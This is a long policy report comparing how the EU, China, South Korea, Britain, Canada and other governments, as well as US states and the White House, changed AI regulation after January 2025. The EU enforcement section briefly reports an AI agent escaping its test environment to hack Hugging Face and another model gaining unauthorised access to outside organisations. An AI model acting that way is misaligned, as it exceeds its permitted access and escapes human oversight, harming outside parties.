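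On 11 February 2025, the day that Vance attacked European regulation in Paris, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The speech can't have caused the withdrawal, because the announcement was part of the Commission's annual work programme, which takes weeks to prepare. At most, officials might have withdrawn the proposal because they expected American complaints.

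A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the postponement alone can prove. Suppose that someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that American pressure or example was a major cause of the EU's change. If it was, they would have expected a postponement with a probability of 90%. If it wasn't, the late standards, Draghi's report and the companies' campaign would still have made one likely, say 75%. After seeing the postponement, the chance that the United States was a major cause is

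(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.75) = 34%

So the postponement raises the estimate by only four points. If the EU had had no other reason to delay, and the chance of a postponement without American influence had been 10% instead of 75%, the postponement would have raised the estimate to 79%.

Other evidence can be added in the same way:

| Evidence | Probability if the US was a major cause | Probability if it wasn't | Updated chance that it was |
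|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 30% |
| The EU postponed the high-risk rules | 90% | 75% | 34% |
| It kept the enforcement date for general-purpose models | 30% | 70% | 18% |
| An official described talks with Washington about the Act | 60% | 40% | 25% |

Other numbers would also be reasonable, and the calculation treats the pieces of evidence as independent, which they may not be. But under most reasonable choices, the enforcement date would still be more informative than the postponement, because its likelihood depends much more on which explanation is correct.

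The partial US return to oversight in June 2026 is a weak test of whether US policy drove the EU's changes. It concerned frontier models, and the EU had never loosened its rules for those, so the EU had nothing to reverse. The dates the Omnibus set for high-risk systems haven't changed, but the US hasn't moved back toward regulating hiring or credit software either.

The EU would probably have postponed the high-risk rules even if Biden's order had stayed in place. The late standards were a reason for delay that few people could dispute, the competitiveness campaign made politicians willing to act on it, and European manufacturers shaped some of the details. American pressure may have strengthened the case for delay inside the Commission, or made the delay somewhat longer. There is no sign that the EU changed its written rules for general-purpose models, where American interests were greatest.

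### Rollback or cosmetic change?

Civil society groups see the Omnibus as a serious retreat. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* introduces a joint analysis by several European organisations, which argue that the EU reopened a carefully negotiated law before some of its most important safeguards had started to apply. They wanted the Commission to work on guidance, standards and enforcement instead. They also fear that the EU will reopen other laws in the name of simplification.

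Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, is disappointed that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Verfassungsblog, 2026). The standards bodies are trying to write rules that work equally well in hospitals, schools and police stations, and a later deadline won't make that easier. Few independent inspectors can check a product under several EU laws at once. Companies also gain little by joining a sandbox, because it shields them from fines if they act in good faith but not from lawsuits. Raposo adds that unclear rules favour whoever has the most lawyers, time and money, so the Act's complexity doesn't necessarily benefit the people it is meant to protect. But Raposo thinks the ban on sexual images is a good rule that closes a real gap.

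These criticisms are more compatible than they sound. The Act's basic design has changed little, as Raposo complains. But someone rejected for a job by a flawed program in early 2027 will lack protections that the EU had promised, and might still lack them in 2029 if the employer keeps using a design that was on sale before the rules took effect. The civil society groups are therefore right that the delay does harm. Whether it was justified depends largely on whether the standards bodies and national authorities use the extra time, and the Omnibus adds no new penalty if they miss another deadline.

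### "Pace the frontier"

Von der Leyen sounded much more worried about AI in her annual speech to the Parliament on 16 September 2026. She warned that advanced models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and described self-improving models as a growing danger. Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* that she said leading companies' own chief executives thought it was time to slow down on such models, and that she called for Europe to "pace the frontier".

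Her promise to slow AI down was weaker than it sounded. In the list of initiatives that accompanied the speech, the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the Commission commits to bringing the main frontier laboratories together and discussing how Europe can support the industry's own efforts to pace development. The list contains no legal limit on training or self-improving models. The Commission also plans to work with countries such as Canada and Britain on testing models and early warning of dangers.

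The speech fully satisfied neither camp. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines and a plan for developers who couldn't show that people would stay in control of their systems. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had helped the industry weaken digital rules. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), members of the Parliament were divided, and sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe.

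Von der Leyen seems to have accepted that Europe is behind. In 2025 the Commission described European AI as essential to the continent's independence, but in 2026 she said Europe didn't need to develop frontier technology to get the greatest value from it. This fits the models of an AI race, in which a country far from the lead gives up little by asking for restraint. Calling for a slowdown is also easier when most of the companies that would have to slow down are American.

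The most concrete new restrictions concern children. Von der Leyen announced an EU Kids Act that would keep children under 13 off social media and bar those under 15 from having their own accounts. Soares and Jahangir expected it to also cover AI chatbots. That would tighten European AI rules, but for domestic reasons, since parents' worries about social media and chatbots don't depend on who governs the United States.

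Meanwhile, the Commission is still trying to cut paperwork. In the same speech, von der Leyen asked member states for a pact against "gold-plating", the practice of adding national requirements on top of EU law. The Commission also plans a "digital fitness check" of the combined burden of the EU's digital laws, due in the first quarter of 2027 according to the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin. That review could lead to further cuts in the AI Act.

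The EU's national leaders held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* that Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who warns about its dangers, briefed them. Europe's plan for very large AI computing centres had stalled by then. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups have urged the leaders to back full enforcement of the AI Act, and that Brussels hopes for a global agreement on AI after the American midterm elections.

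### Early enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to test general-purpose models itself, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It must check how developers of the most advanced models deal with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers inside AI companies.

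The AI Office soon had two serious incidents to deal with. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face over the summer, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies gave the office documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient and formally requested more. Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its panel of independent scientists to discuss such incidents.

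The Act may not cover what happened. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this leaves the office with no authority over the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If the lawyers are right, a developer could cause serious damage in Europe with an unreleased model and face no penalty under the Act, though laws against hacking would still apply.

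The office is also small. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and it has to compete for experts with companies that pay far more. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission plans to rely partly on outside safety firms. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, worries that the office will focus its limited resources on the risks of hacking and loss of control, and neglect discrimination and other harms to people's rights.

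American pressure is now most likely to affect how the Act is enforced. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the Trump administration might treat action under the Act as an attack on American business, as it had done with the EU's other digital laws. The office could avoid a clash without changing the Act by accepting answers with little detail or letting an investigation drag on. In the year before it gained its enforcement powers, the office concentrated on helping companies apply the rules, receiving information from developers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them, according to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). If the office returned to that gentler approach after an American threat, this would suggest that the pressure had worked, although a small office with an uncertain legal case might do the same without a threat.

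## Did China and other governments tighten, loosen or wait?

The EU already had a broad AI law and a very large market when Washington changed course in January 2025. Few other governments had either, so many could still choose whether to regulate at all. China is the most important of these governments because its developers are closest to the American frontier, so it has the strongest reason to drop rules that slow them down. South Korea, Japan, Britain and Canada are American allies, while Brazil, India and Vietnam depend less on Washington for their defence.

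### What did China add to its rules?

By January 2025, China had been regulating consumer AI for nearly three years. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the main rules. Since March 2022, companies have had to file details of the algorithms they use to recommend content. Since January 2023, they have had to label realistic AI-generated faces and voices and check the identity of their users. The rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover training data, content moderation and complaints. Chatbots that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. About 300 services had registered by the end of 2024.

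Even then, the regulators made concessions to industry. Their first draft on generative AI, in April 2023, would have made providers guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, three months later, only required them to take effective steps to improve its accuracy, and it exempted research that isn't open to the public.

China has added four main sets of binding rules since January 2025:

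- Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata.
- Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mention AI for the first time. They promise state support for AI research and better monitoring of its risks, and raise the fines for serious security failures.
- In March 2026 regulators told organisations whose AI work raises ethical risks to set up ethics committees. Some projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need an expert review.
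- Since July 2026, special rules have applied to AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional contact.

The companion rules are the most detailed. Companies can't offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems suicidal, the company must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Companies must also assess a service's safety before launch and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

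Chinese officials gave domestic reasons for the companion rules. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists healthy development of the industry, national security and the protection of individuals' rights among the rules' aims. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) also mentions users' growing emotional dependence. The rules forbid content that incites subversion or violates "socialist core values", which the Communist Party would want to suppress whatever the United States did. The labelling rules can't have been a response to Trump, because the regulator published a draft in September 2024.

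### Did China loosen anything for the race?

In models of an AI race, a close rival drops limits on AI development when the leader does. China had few such limits to drop, and its new rules add few. Its rules on AI companions exclude customer service, work assistants, education and scientific research, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expects them to exclude internal research and development too. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a more powerful model without meeting most of the duties in the new rules until it offers the model to the public.

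China relies on voluntary guidance for frontier risks. A standards body under the internet regulator published an AI safety framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version covers loss of human control and AI help with making weapons, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

The best evidence of loosening is that China's cabinet, the State Council, left a general AI law out of its 2025 legislative plan after including it in the plans for 2023 and 2024. Officials may have worried about slowing Chinese companies just as Washington promised to speed up American ones. But they may equally have preferred narrow rules, which they can write and revise quickly, to one big law.

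Enforcement against harmful content seems to have tightened. The regulator reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2025. Fines remain small, at no more than 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) under the companion rules, even for harm to someone's life or health. But a company with millions of users would fear losing access to them far more than a fine. Officials can order a company to stop offering a service, and app stores must refuse apps that haven't completed the required safety checks.

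One Chinese initiative looks like a response to Washington. On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. At a time when the United States was restricting sales of advanced chips to China, he was complaining about access to technology, not lax American safety rules. His proposal added no duties for Chinese developers. China was competing with the United States for influence over other governments, which it could do without tightening its own rules.

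### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. However, American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met.

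Both governments then published statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", while the Chinese government called it AI. The difference matters little because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems that far surpass people. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

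Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed people should always take part in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

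| Subject | Where the evidence comes from | What the two sides would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Statements from both governments, September | Meet again by November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Statements from both governments, September | Set it up |
| People's role in military decisions | Bessent's television interview, November | Unclear, since no joint text mentions it |
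| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, November | Unclear |

The military understanding would go further than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published that commitment at the time, but the evidence for the new one comes from an interview.

None of these commitments limits what either country's developers can build, so they don't remove the incentive to race. An incident channel could still stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The dialogue's effect is harder to predict, because in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, learning more about a rival can either calm or intensify the race.

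### South Korea brings in its law without the fines

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month before Trump took office. The law took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, as MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026) reports. South Korea became the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with a comprehensive AI law, according to Yoo's *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (2026).

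Like the EU AI Act, the Korean law imposes stricter duties on riskier systems. Companies must tell people when they are using generative or "high-impact" AI. A high-impact system also needs a risk management plan, human oversight and, where possible, an explanation of its results. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* places the law in a line that runs from the EU's Act through Colorado's.

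South Korea's government softened its AI law before it took effect. In September 2025, the science ministry published a draft decree that would suspend fines for a period the ministry hadn't yet decided. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, quotes the ministry as wanting an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The suspension will now last at least a year and covers most investigations as well as fines. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, notes an exception for serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations.

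Min also criticises how few companies the decree covers. Extra safety duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A company that uses another developer's system doesn't need to take separate measures if the developer has met its obligations. The ministry could have added to the list of high-impact uses, but chose not to.

Even without the suspension, breaking the law would cost a large company very little. Failing to label AI-generated content can bring a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,400, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. A company with worldwide revenue of $10 billion that broke the EU's labelling rules could be fined up to 3% of that revenue, or $300 million, which is almost 15,000 times as much.

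The grace period was officially meant to help companies adapt, and the ministry describes its approach as "minimum regulation". It announced the suspension of fines eight months after Trump revoked Biden's order, when the United States was also pressing Seoul over its rules on digital services. In November 2025 South Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in those rules. The timing is consistent with American influence, but a simpler explanation is that South Korea wanted to help its own companies, which also benefit from the suspension. It wants to be one of the world's leading AI powers and has been subsidising its own developers.

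South Korea has kept promoting AI since its AI Basic Act took effect. Under amendments in force since July 2026, public bodies are to consider AI products first when they buy, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). The science ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure next year, and less than 30 billion won on safety. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데*, puts the ratio at 224 to one.

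In November, the presidential committee on AI strategy adopted principles for future legislation, under which ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones and clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them. But they should legislate quickly if AI misuse threatens people's lives or basic rights in ways that current law can't handle. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*, reports that members of parliament had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years. So the government is being cautious even though plenty of politicians want to legislate.

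### Britain and Canada give up on their bills

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to pass binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government left an AI bill out of its 2026 legislative programme, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*.

The UK government gave up its AI bill in stages. In February 2025, the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed it because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. That June, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, postponed it for at least another year in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. His successor, Liz Kendall, told lawmakers in December that she didn't expect a general AI bill in the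 next session either. Hersey's *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* (2025) reports that the government preferred narrower measures, such as protecting children online.

In January 2026, the law firm Lewis Silkin predicted in *AI report card update!* that a "Washington effect" would endure. The *Guardian* report is the strongest evidence for such an effect, since it connects a specific delay to American policy. But its sources were anonymous, and the bill was already late when Trump took office. Britain had also been turning towards growth on its own. On 13 January 2025, a week before the inauguration, the government published a plan to attract data centres and spread the use of AI.

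By late 2026, ministers were giving a different reason. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said on 6 December that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models. His remarks followed a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

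Reynolds's worry is about losing access to AI models, which can happen without losing investment. A developer could keep its London office open and still refuse to sell its best model to British customers. Suppose a developer earns £1 per inhabitant over the life of a model, and a safety rule costs £100 million to meet. In Britain, with about 70 million people, it would lose £30 million by selling the model. In the EU, with about 450 million, it would still make £350 million. A rule that the EU can impose without losing the model could therefore lead a company to withhold it from Britain.

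This argument is weaker if Britain copies rules that the company already follows elsewhere. A developer that has tested a model for the EU could give British officials the same results with little extra work. Reynolds's warning applies mainly to a British law that goes further than the EU's or makes developers wait for a separate approval.

The British government seems unsure how far to go. In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was presenting itself as a world leader while struggling to agree on what the rules should cover. The government has kept half of its manifesto pledge by making it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent.

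Canada's general AI bill failed before Trump took office. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in 2022, would have put duties on high-impact systems and allowed fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. It died on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament. The bill had been stuck in committee for more than a year, and many companies and civil society groups disliked it.

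American policy may be part of the reason Canada has not revived its lapsed AI bill. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said the country would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. He also said that neither the United States nor China wanted to accept constraints. Ministers rarely cite American laxity when explaining domestic AI policy, and Solomon used it as an argument for restraint in regulating.

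### Japan, India, Brazil and Vietnam

Japan went from voluntary guidelines to a law without fines. Its AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, lets the government investigate harm and advise companies, and asks companies to cooperate. The government wanted to address both low investment in AI and public unease about it. An expert panel had recommended this light approach in a December 2024 draft, so Japan had chosen it before the American change.

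India has no general AI law and doesn't plan to write one soon. It published draft guidelines in January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, and the final version that November still relied on existing laws and voluntary measures. But in February 2026 the government required online platforms to label realistic AI-generated content and cut the time they have to remove unlawful material from 36 hours to three. Ministers were responding to deepfakes, which had become a political problem in India well before 2025.

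Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that resembles the EU AI Act. It would ban some uses, regulate high-risk ones and allow fines of up to 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil. The lower house then put off its vote into 2026, amid disputes over copyright and who should enforce the law. Senators had dropped social media algorithms from the list of high-risk systems to get the bill through, so Brazil was compromising before American policy changed.

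Vietnam moved in the opposite direction from Washington. It had no AI law in January 2025, but its parliament passed one that December, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It requires companies to classify their systems by risk and take more precautions with high-risk ones. Systems that were already running get another year to comply, or 18 months in health, education and finance. The law also includes subsidies and supervised test environments, and the government presented it as a way to manage risks while building a national AI industry.

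### Eight countries compared

| Country | Position in January 2025 | Main change since | Status | Direction | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Binding rules on consumer AI | Labels from September 2025, companion rules from July 2026 | In force | Stricter | Security, harmful content, addiction |
| South Korea | Law passed but not yet in force | Law began in January 2026, with most fines suspended | In force, penalties delayed | Laxer than planned | Help companies adapt |
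| Japan | Voluntary guidelines | Law without fines, May 2025 | In force | Barely changed | Low investment and public unease |
| Britain | Government had promised a bill | Ministers postponed it in 2025 and left it out of the 2026 programme | Dropped for now | Laxer than planned | One country can't control frontier AI |
| Canada | Bill had died two weeks before Trump took office | Minister turned away from regulation in June 2025 | Dropped | Laxer than planned | Growth and wider use of AI |
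| Brazil | Senate had passed a bill | Lower house put off its vote into 2026 | Delayed | Waiting | No single reason |
| India | Draft voluntary guidelines | Labels and faster removal, February 2026 | Labels in force | Slightly stricter | Deepfakes |
| Vietnam | No AI law | Law began in March 2026 | In force, with extra time for older systems | Stricter | Manage risks and build an industry |

Of the eight countries, three became stricter, three did less than they had planned, and two barely changed or waited. China, South Korea, Japan, India and Vietnam all have more binding AI law than in January 2025, and none of the eight has repealed a major AI rule that was already in force. The governments that retreated did so only relative to their earlier promises. Bank regulators similarly fell short of their promises while they waited for the United States.

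Four of the eight countries wrote laws or bills around risk categories like the EU's, and two of these, South Korea's and Vietnam's, took effect. Both began applying duties to high-risk or high-impact systems in early 2026, while the Digital Omnibus delayed the EU's equivalent duties until December 2027. The Korean fines and Vietnam's extra time for older systems make these earlier starts less significant. Even so, the EU's model kept spreading for at least a year after the US government turned against it.

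### Did they follow the United States?

Much of what happened after January 2025 had begun earlier. By then, Canada's bill had died, Japan's panel had recommended a light law, China had published draft labelling rules, and the Brazilian and Indian governments had chosen their general approach. The developments most likely to reflect American influence are therefore Britain's repeated delays, South Korea's suspended fines and Canada's decision not to revive its bill.

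All three of these countries are American allies. If three of the eight countries had retreated at random, the chance that all three would be among the four allies is

4/56 = 7%

That looks like decent evidence that allies follow the United States. But Canada's bill died before the American change. If one leaves Canada out of the retreats and counts only Britain and South Korea, the chance that both would be allies rises to

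6/28 = 21%

The allies also have other things in common that could explain their retreats. They are rich democracies that want AI companies of their own, and their governments spent 2025 worrying about weak growth. The link with the alliance also depends on how Japan and South Korea are classed. It would be stronger if Japan's law counted as a retreat because it has no fines, and weaker if South Korea counted as stricter because its law is now in force.

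Dependence on the American market explains even less. Vietnam sent about 30% of its goods exports to the United States in 2024, a larger share than any of the other seven countries except Canada. Yet it passed a new AI law in a year when Trump had threatened it with a 46% tariff. If trade determined AI rules, Vietnam should have been among the first to back away from regulation. However, its law places little burden on American companies, so Washington had little reason to press Vietnam about it.

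None of the eight governments seems to have cited looser American rules as a reason for tightening its own. The reasons they gave for new rules were deepfakes, addicted teenagers, national security or public distrust. China also justified its rules on domestic grounds, though it had no reason to avoid criticising Washington in public, as other governments might. The reaction slope for these countries is therefore probably zero or slightly positive. The evidence for a positive slope comes mostly from Britain and Canada, where reports or ministers linked the retreat from regulation to American policy.

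If the followers were copying the United States closely, they should have moved back towards oversight when it did in June 2026. Six months later, Reynolds was still rejecting a British law. The Korean government had started revising its guidelines on high-impact AI amid calls to slow the technology down, but said there was "no room" for a slowdown, according to Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). Neither case is a fair test yet, because parliaments need longer than six months to write a law and the new American review of frontier models is voluntary. Britain could match the new American policy without passing a law, because its AI Security Institute already tests some companies' models before release by agreement with the developers.

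## Why did the United States itself turn back toward oversight?

Foreign governments watching American AI policy saw the White House removing federal rules while states passed the first American laws written for frontier models. By June 2026, the White House itself was asking to examine those models before release.

### What the states require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, better known as SB 53, in September 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as filling a void that Congress had left open. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must:

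- publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model
- tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
- protect employees who report serious dangers

A catastrophic risk here means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Breaking the law can cost a company up to $1 million per violation.

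New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, days after Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws in court. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with SB 315, which Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls the strongest framework in the country. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, treats the three laws as a group built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

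These laws work partly as national rules, for much the same reason that California's exhaust limits spread. A developer can't publish a safety framework only for Californians, and once it has written one, it saves nothing by ignoring it in Texas. SB 53 probably changed companies' behavior less than its national reach suggests, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published such frameworks voluntarily. But a company that ignores its own framework now risks a fine as well as damage to its reputation.

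SB 53 gives California no power to stop a dangerous model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a national law would need emergency powers for when officials learn that a catastrophe is about to happen.

### The fight over overriding them

Opponents of these laws wanted Congress to override them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December, Congress passed a defence bill with provisions on military AI but no ban on state AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* found the parties divided over preemption even in bills to protect children online. Trump kept pressing for preemption with an order that month and a framework in March 2026, but neither could repeal a state law.

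In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report accidents to the Commerce Department and accept outside audits. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preempting state laws a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

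The draft closely followed the laws it would have displaced. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found only a few notable differences. For example, the draft dropped the requirement that a catastrophe come from a single incident.

On 23 July, just seven weeks after the draft, the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* presents that speed as somewhat surprising. The bill would still have overridden the frontier laws of all three states. Scott Peters, one of its backers, praised it for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork" (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but the full House had voted on none. Trahan's December revision of the FRONTIER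 Act did not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte had not formally joined it.

Preemption had opponents in both parties. Some conservatives defend states' powers, and many Democrats feared that Congress would remove state protections without replacing them with anything as strong. The campaign for preemption may also have hurt its own cause. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, published after Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May, argues that opponents of regulation spent a year blocking federal rules. The states had more reason to act while Washington did nothing.

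### From Mythos to a 30-day review

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model very good at finding flaws in software. The company feared that criminals would use it to break into computer systems, so it withheld it from general release and gave it to a small group of partners. Within a month the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In May several large developers agreed to let the government examine models before release (Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*).

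Under a leaked draft of Trump's executive order, the government would have asked developers for access to their models 90 days before public release, ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reports. The order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, reduced this to a maximum of 30 days. Under the signed order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. The access period therefore ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

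Under the order, only a model's hacking ability determines whether it is reviewed. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be reviewed.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August and kept it secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026).

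### The September accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a broader accord with Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta signed the accord, which no regulator enforces, though it had refused to sign the EU's code of practice a year earlier.

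Trump then put a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of the subject. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its leaders. The force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force commissioned a study of risks from hacking, biology and loss of control over models, and began building a system for companies to report incidents. Its leaders said they wouldn't tolerate late reports, but discussed no new rules that would let them punish a company for reporting late.

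On 3 December the force and the six companies set dates. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

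The accord carries no penalties. Trump has called it "morally binding", while Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it "nonbinding".

| Date in 2026 | Federal measure | What it asks of developers | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order | Early access to models that are good at hacking | None |
| June | Commerce Department directive to Anthropic | Keep foreigners from using two models | Those in export law |
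| 29 September | Accord with six companies | Controls, audits and board oversight | None |
| October | Super Intelligence Force | Prompt reports of incidents | None announced |
| 3 December | Deadlines under the accord | Steps by the end of December and January | None |

### Does the government already approve models?

In the week of the new deadlines, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The June order contradicts this, stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In July a White House official told CNBC that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" (ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to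 frontier AI models* (2026)).

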